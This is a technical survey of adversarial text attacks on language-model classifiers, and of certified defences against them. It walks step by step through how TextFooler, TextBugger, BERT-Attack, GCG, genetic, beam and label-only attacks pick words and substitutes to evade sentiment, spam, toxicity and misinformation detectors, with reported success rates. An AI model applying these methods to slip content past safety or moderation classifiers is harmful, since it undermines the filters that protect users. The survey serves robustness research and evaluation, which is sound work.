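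Without the fluency term, the attack put strings such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage" into an AG News item about Turkey's application to join the European Union. With the term, every word was real, but "European Commission" had become "eurozone Union", and the talks were now with Barcelona. GPT-2 classified this version as Business instead of World with 100% confidence. A reader would probably still label it World, but would find it odd that the EU was holding accession talks with a Spanish city.

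An attack may also choose tokens that the classifier's software doesn't reproduce when it splits the text. For example, the attack may choose "jui" and "cy" to spell "juicy", but the software may split the word into "juic" and "y", so the classifier receives different input from the one the attacker optimised. Guo's team found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and they measured accuracy after splitting the text again.

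GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and it needs one adjustable parameter for every vocabulary token at every position. A 500-token review with a 30,000-token vocabulary therefore requires 15 million parameters. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the same Gumbel-softmax method to pieces of words and adds terms that limit changes in appearance and length.

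### TextGrad: choosing where and what to change

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) makes the search much smaller. A language model first generates replacements that fit each position. The attack discards opposites listed in the dictionary database WordNet and changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It then optimises the probability of changing each position and the probability of choosing each candidate if that position changes.

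At each step, TextGrad draws 20 versions of the text from these probabilities, averages their gradients and updates the probabilities. If the new values break a constraint, for instance by exceeding the budget for changes, the method moves them to the nearest permitted values. This procedure is called projected gradient descent in research on image attacks. Once the predicted label changes, the adversarial term becomes zero and the method optimises only fluency.

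The random draws substantially raise the success rate. On AG News with BERT as the victim model, the full method succeeded 74.5% of the time. The rate fell to 68.9% without restarts from new starting points, and to 54.2% without restarts or sampling.

Hou and colleagues ran their own attack and the earlier gradient attacks on BERT, but they did not test Yelp or IMDB. HotFlip and TextGrad could change up to 25% of each text, while GBDA had no fixed limit.

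| Attack | Success on SST sentences | Success on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 74.5% |

HotFlip scores 56% here and 2% in the original paper, but the two tests used different classifiers and very different rules about which words were permitted. GBDA's success rate on AG News drops from the 97% implied by Guo's figures to 70%. Hou's team gave similarity a high weight because they found the altered texts very poor at lower weights.

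TextGrad's success rate also depends heavily on how much of each text it can change. On the SST sentences, it succeeded 31.6% of the time with a limit of 5%, 56.8% with 10% and 93.5% with 25%.

Even within these limits, many of the "successful" texts did not keep their original label. Hou's team took 100 sentences on which TextGrad had succeeded and asked four people to label the altered versions. On average, they gave the original label to only 43.5%. With two labels to choose from, random guessing would match the original half the time, so many of these texts had probably changed sentiment, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 93.5% success rate greatly overstates how often TextGrad produces valid adversarial examples.

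The paper also finds, as HotFlip did, that training with embedding noise gives little protection, this time with a stronger victim model. Under the TextGrad attack, an ordinary BERT had 6.0% accuracy, and four versions trained with noise in the embeddings had between 6.5% and 10.2%. Training on texts produced by TextGrad raised accuracy under attack to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences from 93.1% to 80.4%.

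### Larger language models as classifiers

These victim models are small by recent standards. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models withstand the attacks better. They used two families of open language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). To turn each model into a classifier, they replaced its output layer with one that gives a label, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples. The tasks included recognising spam emails and judging whether IMDB film reviews were positive.

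Howe's team used GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which other researchers had developed to get forbidden answers out of chat models. The attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text and leaves the rest unchanged. In each round, it computes the gradient for these tokens, much as HotFlip does, uses it to pick promising swaps, and keeps the swap that works best when tested. The team ran the attack separately for each text. The added tokens aren't fluent and a reader would notice them, but a film review followed by ten stray tokens normally keeps its label. The researchers checked this by hand on a sample.

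Larger models seemed harder to fool on IMDB, where GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

Accuracy on ordinary texts does little to explain the difference, since even the smallest model of each family was at least 98% accurate on spam. Howe and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not reliably more robust unless its developers also train it to resist attacks. They varied the attack's strength by task, so the success rates on spam and IMDB are not directly comparable.

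Running GCG for longer raised its success rate against every model, whereas the effect of model size depended on the model family. Larger Pythia models took more rounds to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each round uses more compute on a larger model, so the total compute needed for an attack still rises with model size in both families.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. For the Pythia spam classifiers, if the defender doubled the computation spent on training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage.

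The protection also depended on where the attack put the extra tokens. The models had trained on texts with those tokens at the end. When the attack put them 90% of the way through the text instead, the larger models stayed fairly robust and the smaller ones did less well. When it put them at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, whatever its size.

### Proving that no substitution works

When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed a substitution that changes the label. A certified bound rules out the second possibility by proving that no permitted substitution can change the label.

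*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation to certify that no permitted word substitutions can change a classifier's prediction. At each position, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number in the embedding across the permitted words. It then carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. In a weighted sum, the highest possible output uses the top of an interval where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. The text is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label. Even when there are trillions of combinations of substitutions, a single pass covers them all.

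In the soup review, "cold" or "chilly" contributes between −1.2 and −0.4, and "rude" or "curt" between −1.5 and −0.3. Adding 1.0 for "good" puts s between −1.7 and +0.3. The interval extends above 0, so the review is not certified, which is correct because making both swaps changes the label. If "curt" had a weight of −0.7, the highest possible s would be −0.1 and the review would be certified.

The intervals are exact in this example, but they become too wide in deeper networks. Suppose two units both copy the value for "rude" or "curt", and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two intervals as independent and returns a range from −1.2 to +1.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that interval bounds for BERT were too loose to use.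 Its own method certified 90.58% on Yelp and 76.45% on IMDB.

Researchers can also train a network to keep its intervals narrow. In the 2019 paper, a network trained this way reached 75% adversarial accuracy on IMDB. However, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that the training lowered a CNN's ordinary accuracy on IMDB from 89.7% to 81.7%.

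Bouri and Saoud instead limit how steeply the output can change. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input number j, an upper limit on the slope at every possible input. If a substitution changes the input numbers by δ_j, then

|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

For the toy classifier, P(negative) changes by at most 0.25 per unit change in s. Replacing "rude" with "curt" moves s by 1.2, so P(negative) can fall by at most 0.30, from 0.85 to 0.55, and the label stays negative. The actual value after the swap is 0.62. Making both swaps moves s by 2.0, so the bound allows P(negative) to fall to 0.35 and no longer guarantees that the label stays negative.

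Adding the entries of M to the training loss tends to keep the network's slopes small. On IMDB, one epoch of this training took 25 seconds for a BiLSTM, compared with almost five minutes when training with interval bounds.

*S-GBT*, the 2026 successor, also limits curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Its formula adds a curvature term to the one above. But M already covers the steepest slope anywhere, so for a given network the extra term can only weaken the guarantee. The term would help if the formula used the actual slope at the original text instead of M. For the swap to "curt", that version gives a minimum P(negative) of 0.62, almost exactly the true value. Any benefit from the published method must therefore come from training smoother networks.

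Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but that number matches their networks' accuracy under one particular attack. A different attack reduced the same networks' accuracy to about 76%. If that attack used only permitted substitutions, no valid certificate could have covered 84.3% of the texts.

*S-GBT* reports 90.7% accuracy under attack on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, but this counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, so about 57% of all texts would still be classified correctly under attack. The earlier method's 67.3% appears to include the initial errors. If so, the reported gain of 23.4 points is actually a loss. The paper also calculates its bound for only the last LSTM cell in each direction, which by itself proves nothing about the label that the whole network gives.

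### Bracketing the true robustness

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines a text's maximum safe radius as the largest number of words that an attacker can replace, in any permitted way, without changing the label. Attacks give upper bounds on this radius, and proofs give lower bounds. For instance, an adversarial example with four replacements shows that the radius is at most three, while a proof that covers every combination of up to two replacements shows that it is at least two.

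If an attacker can make only the two listed swaps in the soup review, the review's radius is exactly one, because the label changes only when they make both.

If an attack may replace only a few words, a computer can check every combination of replacements. With eight synonyms per word, a 13-word review has 104 versions with one replacement and 4,992 with two. A 200-word review has about 1.3 million versions with two replacements and 265 billion with four, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Yang and colleagues fooled BERT on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews by replacing 4.5 words on average, which is too many to check exhaustively in a long review.

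They also estimated how common adversarial examples are by drawing random substitutions. In more than 90% of the regions they examined, BERT kept the correct label with a probability above 0.9. Adversarial examples therefore exist for most reviews but make up a small share of each review's possible versions. This helps explain why BERT handles ordinary noise but still fails against a deliberate search.

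Across a test set, the share of texts that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and after-attack accuracy is an upper bound. These bounds apply together only if the attack and the proof concern the same classifier and the same permitted substitutions. For example, a certificate based on eight listed synonyms per word does not cover a ninth synonym or a misspelling.

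## Black-box attacks that see confidence scores

An attacker without access to gradients can still find out which words a classifier relies on by changing one word at a time and observing the effect on the confidence scores. Each test requires a query, so these attacks differ mainly in which changes they try and how soon they stop.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later papers use as a standard of comparison. It begins by ranking the words. The attacker submits the original text, then submits it again with each word deleted in turn. The importance of a word w is the resulting fall in F_y, the confidence score of the correct label y:

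I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

If deleting the word changes the predicted label, the attacker adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves that word further up the ranking. On the soup review, the 13 deletions give these results:

| Deleted word | s | P(negative) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| cold | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| any of the ten words with weight 0 | −1.7 | 0.85 | 0 |
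| good | −2.7 | 0.94 | −0.09 |

"Good" has negative importance because removing it makes the review look even more negative. TextFooler then skips stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") because replacing them would spoil the grammar.

The attacker now works down the list, starting with the most important word:

1. Find up to 50 nearby words in the counter-fitted embeddings, each with a cosine similarity to the original word above 0.7.
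2. Drop those with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining word into the text, and drop it if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that produces sentence embeddings, rates the new text as too different.
4. Submit the surviving versions to the victim model.

If any candidate replacements change the label, the attacker picks the most similar of these to the original and stops. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

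Suppose five candidates for "rude" survive the filters, including "curt" and "impolite". "Curt" lowers P(negative) to 0.62, but "impolite" lowers it to 0.55, because it isn't on the toy classifier's short word list and so gets weight 0. The label is still negative, so the attacker keeps "impolite" and moves on to "cold". Replacing "cold" with "chilly" lowers P(negative) to 0.35, and replacing it with "icy" lowers it to 0.27. Both flip the label, so the attacker now chooses by sentence-encoder similarity to the original instead of by P(negative). If "icy" is the closer match, the result is "The soup was icy, the waiter was impolite, but the dessert was good", which is as much of a complaint as the original. Real classifiers may have the same weakness wherever they have learned less about a word than about its more common synonyms.

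The attack took one query for the original, 13 for the deletions and five for each of the two replaced words, or 24 in total. The filters added no queries, because the attacker runs them without the victim model. If the attacker had needed to try five candidates for each of the six words that aren't stop words, the total would have been 44. Those six words allow 46,655 altered versions, far more than the search has to test. But the search never revises an earlier choice, and it can miss replacements that work only in combination.

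The paper is ambiguous about which text the similarity check compares candidates with. In the prose, the attacker compares each candidate with the original text, but in the pseudocode, the attacker compares it with the version just before the latest swap. Under the pseudocode, several small changes could each pass the threshold and still add up to a large one.

Jin's team attacked 1,000 test texts from each of several datasets. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after the attack.

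| Victim model | Yelp | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 93.8 → 1.1 | 89.2 → 0.0 | 91.5 → 1.5 |
| LSTM | 96.0 → 2.1 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 91.3 → 3.8 |
| BERT | 97.0 → 6.6 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 94.2 → 12.5 |

BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell from 97.0% to 6.6%, which is a 93% success rate for the attack. (The paper's running text gives the accuracies as 95.6% and 6.8%.) The attack changed 13.9% of the words and used 827 queries on average, with an average semantic similarity of 0.74. BERT was more robust than the older networks on all three datasets. On AG News, the attack had to replace 22% of the words, which lowered the similarity to 0.57.

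The team also attacked a fake news detector, whose accuracy under attack stayed between 16% and 19%, depending on the network. It was easy to make real articles look fake to the detector, but much harder to make fake ones look real. An attacker who wants to spread false stories needs the fake ones to look real, so the overall success rate overstates that threat.

Most of TextFooler's strength comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words, keeping the share of changed words the same, BERT's accuracy on AG News fell only to 80.8%, compared with 12.5% under the full method. The sentence-similarity filter has a smaller effect. Without it, BERT's accuracy on IMDB after the attack was 11.2% instead of 13.6%, and the attack needed 884 queries instead of 1,134. But the filter removes some bad substitutes. In a sentence about computer-animated faces, the full attack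 replaced "expressive" with "affective", while the version without the filter replaced it with "diction".

Adversarial training gave BERT little protection. On single sentences from film reviews, accuracy under a fresh TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

### TextBugger: misspellings, and sentences before words

TextFooler needs a good synonym. TextBugger, which Li and colleagues published the year before, can get by without one, because it may also damage the word. It tries five edits, which the paper calls bugs:

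- insert a space ("aw ful"), in words of fewer than six letters;
- delete a letter other than the first or last ("clichs");
- swap two neighbouring letters inside the word ("fooilsh");
- replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard ("fo0lish");
- replace the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding space ("silly").

The misspellings work because the classifier has a fixed vocabulary. Many classifiers of the time treated every string outside that vocabulary as the same "unknown" word, which carries no sentiment, while a reader easily recovers the original word. In the soup review, "ru de" and "c0ld" would both get weight 0, so P(negative) would drop to 0.27 even though the meaning hasn't changed.

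TextBugger also saves queries by ranking sentences before words. The attacker submits each sentence separately, sets aside any that the classifier labels differently from the whole text, and starts with the sentence that gets the highest score for the correct label. The attacker then ranks the words in that sentence by deleting them one at a time. For a review of ten sentences with 20 words each, ranking every word would take 200 queries. An attack that succeeds within the top-ranked sentence takes ten queries to test the sentences, 20 to rank the words, and five for each word the attacker tries to alter. The method relies on the observation that most sentences in a review report facts and only a few express the opinion.

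For each word, the attacker keeps whichever edit lowers the score the most. In one example, six edits took a CNN from 99.8% confidence that a film review was negative to 81.0% confidence that it was positive. One edit only capitalised "no". The team suspected that the embeddings had separate entries for capitalised words.

In 2018 the team ran the attack on ten targets, using film reviews from IMDB. Nine were commercial sentiment services, and the other was Facebook's fastText, a model the team had downloaded.

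| Target | Accuracy before | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2% | 8.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0% | 1.4% |
| fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
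| Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7% | 6.1% |

An earlier misspelling attack, DeepWordBug, changed 10% of the words in each review and succeeded on 9.5% to 79.6% of the reviews. It picks its edits at random, whereas TextBugger tests all five of its edit types. TextBugger succeeded 58% to 82% of the time against five detectors of toxic comments, including Google's Perspective.

These figures are out of date because the companies have since changed their services. Li's team reported the flaws to them before publication, and was told that the next version would fix them. Even at the time, a spelling checker offered a simple partial defence. When the team passed the altered reviews through Microsoft's spelling checker first, TextBugger's success rate on five of the targets fell to between 21% and 32%. But the checker corrected fewer than one in ten of the whole-word replacements, so an attacker who expects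 a spelling checker can use more of those.

### BERT-Attack: candidates that fit the context

A synonym list gives the same candidates for a word whatever sentence it appears in. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead gets its candidates from BERT as it is before being fine-tuned as a classifier. At that stage, BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it can produce candidates that fit the word's place in the sentence.

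The attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It leaves the text unmasked when generating candidate replacements, so that the suggestions stay closer to the original meaning. If the last word of "I like the cat" were masked, the language model would rate "dog" just as likely as "cat". One pass through the language model gives suggestions for every position in the text, without querying the victim. If BERT splits a rare word into pieces, the attack recombines suggested pieces and keeps the combinations that the model rates most likely.

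A masked language model does not distinguish synonyms from opposites, since "the waiter was polite" and "the waiter was rude" are equally natural. For sentiment tasks, the attack therefore uses a dictionary to remove opposites, but the paper acknowledges that opposites and unrelated words sometimes still get through. One successful attack changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it" in a favourable IMDB review, which the classifier then labelled negative.

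Li, Ma and their co-authors compared their attack on BERT with TextFooler and with the genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018:

| Attack | Yelp: accuracy after | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: queries | IMDB: accuracy after | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
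| Genetic attack | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |

BERT-Attack fools the classifier only slightly more often than TextFooler, but on Yelp it changes a third as many words. Its replacement words don't have to be close synonyms, so each one probably has a larger effect on the prediction. It also stops at the first candidate that flips the label, while TextFooler tests every candidate for the word and picks the most similar, which is part of why BERT-Attack needs fewer queries. On IMDB, BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the genetic attack.

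### Genetic search

The genetic attack is slow because it maintains a population of altered texts. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a recent version, GAversary, whose steps are typical. The attacker creates a set of altered texts, each with up to five random replacements, and scores them all with the victim model. Texts that come closer to changing the label are more likely to become parents. Two parents produce a child, which inherits each of their replacements with a probability of one half. The attacker then mutates the children by adding or changing a replacement, and they become the next generation.

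Suppose one parent is the soup review with only "rude" replaced by "curt", and the other is the same review with only "cold" replaced by "chilly". Neither parent changes the label, but the one child in four that inherits both replacements does. The search can thus combine replacements it found separately. Because GAversary picks the words to change at random, it can also replace words with low individual importance. However, it uses many queries on texts that don't contribute to a successful attack.

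Earlier genetic attacks mutated a word by replacing it with one of its neighbours in an embedding space. GAversary hides the word, uses up to four words on each side to predict a point in the embedding space, and looks for replacements near that point. It keeps the replacement that moves the classifier's scores furthest towards the wrong label. The paper compares GAversary with BAE, which like BERT-Attack relies on a masked language model, and A2T, which uses gradients to rank the words. The table shows results with BERT as the victim model.

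| Attack | Film-review sentences: accuracy | Words changed | Queries | AG News: accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.2% | – | – | 95.1% | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

GAversary does the most damage but also changes the most words, and it has no rule about part of speech or similarity. It replaced "mr" with "mister", which keeps the meaning, but also "the" with "per", which is ungrammatical. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from genetic search and how much from looser rules. Singh and colleagues recommend the attack for offline testing, where finding every weakness matters more than realistic wording.

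The query counts also seem too low for the method. The paper's table of settings lists 30 generations of 20 texts, so a failed search should evaluate about 600 versions. More than three-quarters of the attacks on BERT failed on AG News, yet the average is 218 queries. Repeated texts, which need no second query, may explain part of the gap.

### Beam search

BeamAttack is a compromise between the greedy and genetic methods. Like HotFlip, it uses a beam search, keeping the best k altered texts at each step instead of one. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier attack of that name. At each word, the attacker tries b replacements from a masked language model in each of the k texts, submits the results to the classifier, and keeps the best k. The attacker may also delete the word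 or leave it alone. The search continues until several versions, usually ten, have fooled the classifier, and the attacker then selects the one closest to the original.

The team added a second way to rank words, called LIME. It submits hundreds of randomly altered versions of the text and fits a weighted sum to the returned scores. The result is a toy classifier like the one for restaurant reviews, valid only for texts close to the original, and its weights are used to rank the words. LIME helped on some tasks and did worse on others, and it needed many more queries. In one test on BERT, it raised a combined measure of success and similarity from 0.78 to 0.80 but used 5,520 queries per text instead of 733.

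The targets were classifiers for five kinds of misinformation. Against BERT, the results were as follows:

| Task | BERT-Attack: success | Queries | BeamAttack: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news style | 96% | 648 | 100% | 4,328 |
| Propaganda | 70% | 80 | 98% | 1,373 |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 147 | 100% | 1,391 |
| Rumours on Twitter | 44% | 774 | 80% | 10,619 |
| COVID-19 misinformation | 74% | 162 | 98% | 2,629 |

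The abstract reports a success rate above 99%, but the paper's analysis reports 97.16%, which is close to the average of the individual results. BeamAttack did nearly as well against an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fooling it on 87% to 100% of the texts, compared with 32% to 79% for BERT-Attack. Adversarial training on known attacks evidently gave little protection against BeamAttack's more thorough search.

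Again, some of the success comes from changing the text's meaning. The search favors any word that changes the scores, and it inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. It turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". In a separate evaluation, human raters found that only 7% of the sampled texts kept their original meaning. Fazla and colleagues blame the language model, which proposes words that fit the sentence regardless of the word they replace.

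A wider beam improves the attack but requires far more queries. On 30 propaganda texts, widening the beam from 10 to 100, and increasing the number of replacements with it, raised the success rate from 93% to 100% and the combined measure from 0.44 to 0.55. It also raised the average number of queries from about 530 to 16,500, and few services would let an outsider submit that many variations on one paragraph.

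### Do gradients make an attack stronger?

Guo and colleagues, who developed GBDA, blame the limited success of earlier text attacks partly on their reliance on black-box queries. Hou and colleagues likewise present TextGrad as an improvement on query attacks. Greater access to a classifier affects only how quickly an attacker finds altered texts that fool it, not which altered texts do.

If the rules permit a few dozen synonyms for each word, a score-based attacker can try them all and measure their true effects, which the gradient would only estimate. In the soup review, attackers with and without gradients find the same useful swaps, but the one without gradients needs a couple of dozen queries to find them. Gradients should matter more when any token may go in any position, as in GBDA, because there are too many options to test one at a time.

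TextBugger's results don't isolate the effect of using the gradient, because its white-box and black-box versions were tested on different classifiers. Both versions make the same five edits, but the white-box version ranks words by the gradient of the correct label's score instead of by deletion. The team ran the white-box version on classifiers it had trained itself. On IMDB, it succeeded on 95.2% of the reviews against a logistic regression, 90.5% against a CNN and 86.7% against an LSTM. The team ran the black-box version on the ten targets in the table above, where its success rate ranged from 65.7% to 100%.

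In the same experiment, success depended heavily on parts of the method other than the attacker's access to the model. Two white-box attacks that add noise to the embeddings succeeded on only 36.2% and 23.9% of the reviews against the same CNN, while the version of TextBugger with the same access reached 90.5%.

Jin's team compared TextFooler's 99.7% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB with a rate of 86.7% for TextBugger. The second figure matches TextBugger's white-box result, so TextFooler appears to have outperformed an attack with more access to the model. However, the two teams trained different LSTMs and allowed different edits.

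In a better-designed comparison, Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler and five white-box methods, including HotFlip, on the same three classifiers and compared the altered texts at roughly equal attack strength. FGM, FGVM and DeepFool add noise to the embeddings, and TYC does the same but swaps the new words in one at a time. The table shows results at the strongest attack level for the BiLSTM with attention on Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens. BLEU measures how many words and phrases the original and altered texts share, and semantic similarity is multiplied by 100.

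| Attack | Access | Accuracy after | BLEU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | scores only | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| HotFlip | white-box | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| TYC | white-box | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 |
| FGVM | white-box | 77.8% | 4.6 | −20.9 |
| DeepFool | white-box | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 |
| FGM | white-box | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 |

TextFooler had the least access to the model but produced by far the best texts. It was also the only attack with rules about synonyms, part of speech and sentence similarity, so this result doesn't show that gradients are useless. HotFlip's BLEU score is close to TextFooler's, so it left most of each review intact, yet its similarity score is less than half as high. The difference must come mainly from the replacement words it chose. Without a synonym rule, the swap that raises the error most in a favourable review is likely to put in an unfavourable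 word.

The scoring is also biased because Xu's team measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the same model that TextFooler uses to reject candidates. TextFooler had therefore already discarded the texts that would have scored worst.

Those rules can also limit an attack's strength. On the CNN, TextFooler could not reduce accuracy below about 87%, while HotFlip reduced it to 70.8%. When each attack could change only one word, neither was consistently stronger. Against the BiLSTM with attention, a single swap by TextFooler cut accuracy on the short Yelp reviews by about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for HotFlip. On film-review sentences, HotFlip was stronger, reducing accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%, compared with 49.9% for TextFooler. HotFlip was consistently faster, taking 0.3 seconds for each short Yelp review, compared with one second for TextFooler.

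Guo's team reports results for GBDA that look more favourable to gradient-based attacks. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, with average similarity in brackets.

| Attack | Access | Yelp | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | white-box | 4.7% (0.92) | 3.0% (0.92) | 2.5% (0.82) |
| BERT-Attack | scores only | 5.1% (0.77) | 11.4% (0.86) | 10.6% (0.63) |
| TextFooler | scores only | 6.6% (0.74) | 13.6% (0.86) | 12.6% (0.57) |
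| BAE | scores only | 12.0% (0.90) | 24.0% (0.95) | 13.0% (0.75) |

GBDA leaves the lowest accuracy on every dataset, and only BAE on IMDB has a higher similarity. But GBDA optimises similarity directly and may use any token in the vocabulary, so its advantage does not come only from its access to gradients. Guo's team apparently took the Yelp results for TextFooler and BERT-Attack from the BERT-Attack paper. The results are identical, down to the average number of queries, although the classifier in that paper started at 95.6% accuracy and the one Guo's team used started at 97.3%.

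Such figures can vary widely even for the same attack. Guo's team reports that BAE cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 13.0%, while the GAversary paper reports a drop from the same starting accuracy to only 81.6%. This gap of nearly 70 points is larger than any difference between attacks in the table. Both teams used a BERT classifier from the TextAttack library, but the average similarity was 0.75 in the first case and 0.93 in the second, so the first run must have accepted much looser substitutes.

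*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compares black-box search methods while holding the set of permitted changes constant, or while giving every method the same search budget. None of the comparisons between gradient-based and query-based attacks described so far controls for either.

Hou's team came closest to a like-for-like comparison. Their attack, TextGrad, takes its candidate words from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack and BAE do, so the candidates are at least of the same type. The team ran all the attacks on single sentences from film reviews, first against an ordinary BERT and then against one trained on adversarial examples from TextFooler.

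| Attack | Uses gradients | Success: ordinary BERT | Success: retrained BERT | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | no | 82.8% | 43.6% | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | no | 86.4% | 76.4% | 1.69 |
| BAE | no | 86.6% | 77.5% | 1.15 |
| GBDA | yes | 85.7% | 79.7% | 11.44 |
| TextGrad | yes | 93.5% | 81.8% | 3.65 |

TextGrad beats the best query attack by about seven points on the ordinary BERT and four on the retrained one. GBDA, which has the same access as TextGrad, does slightly worse than BERT-Attack and BAE on the ordinary model. TextFooler does much worse on the retrained model, as expected, because that model was trained against it. TextGrad's altered texts were also the most natural, as scored by a language model. Some of its lead may come from running two to three times as long per text as BERT-Attack and BAE and from being able to restart from new points after a failure.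 With candidates of the same type, using gradients therefore added at most a few points.

Ranking words by gradient saves queries because it takes one backward pass instead of one query per word. In the GAversary experiments, A2T, which ranks words this way, needed 18 queries per film-review sentence, while BAE needed 63. Not all of that difference is a true saving, since A2T also fooled BERT much less often. Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, and anyone who has those can run their own copy of the classifier as often as they like, so they have the least need to save queries.

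## Black-box attacks that see only the label, and attacks without queries

TextFooler and similar attacks delete one word at a time and measure how the confidence score changes. On the soup review, deleting "rude" lowers P(negative) from 0.85 to 0.55, more than deleting any other word. But the label stays "negative" after each of the 13 deletions, so an attacker who sees only the label uses 13 queries without learning which words matter.

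One way around this is to hide several words at once. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) submits as many randomly masked versions of the text as it has words, fits a weighted sum to the returned labels, and ranks the words by their weights. BeamAttack's LIME ranking works the same way but fits confidence scores instead of labels.

In the toy classifier, the label turns positive only if the mask covers both "cold" and "rude" and leaves "good" in place. If each word has an even chance of being masked, this happens in one version out of eight. Among 13 versions, the attacker can expect one or two positive labels and has an 18% chance of getting none. The ranking is rough because any other word masked in those one or two versions looks as important as "rude".

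LimeAttack then has to choose synonyms without a score to show whether a swap helps. Its beam search carries forward a mixture of partly altered texts, of which a third are the closest to the original in meaning, a third are the furthest from it, and a third are chosen at random. Zhu and colleagues found that ranking the texts by similarity alone did not give the best success rate.

### Flipping the label first

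Most label-only attacks work in the opposite direction. They follow Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, whose attack later papers call HLBB, HLGA or HLA. The attacker makes the classifier wrong first and repairs the text afterwards:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label flips.
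2. Put original words back for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Look for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed, again keeping the label wrong.

Suppose the attacker happens to pick "soup", "cold" and "rude", and changes them to "broth", "chilly" and "impolite". The label is still negative after two swaps and turns positive after the third, when s reaches +0.6. The attacker then puts each original word back in turn. The label stays positive with "soup" back, but returns to negative with "cold" back (s = −0.2) and with "rude" back (s = −0.9).

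These six queries reveal the two words that 13 deletions could not. The original review is too far from the point where the label changes for any single deletion to change it. The altered review is much closer, so one word can change its label.

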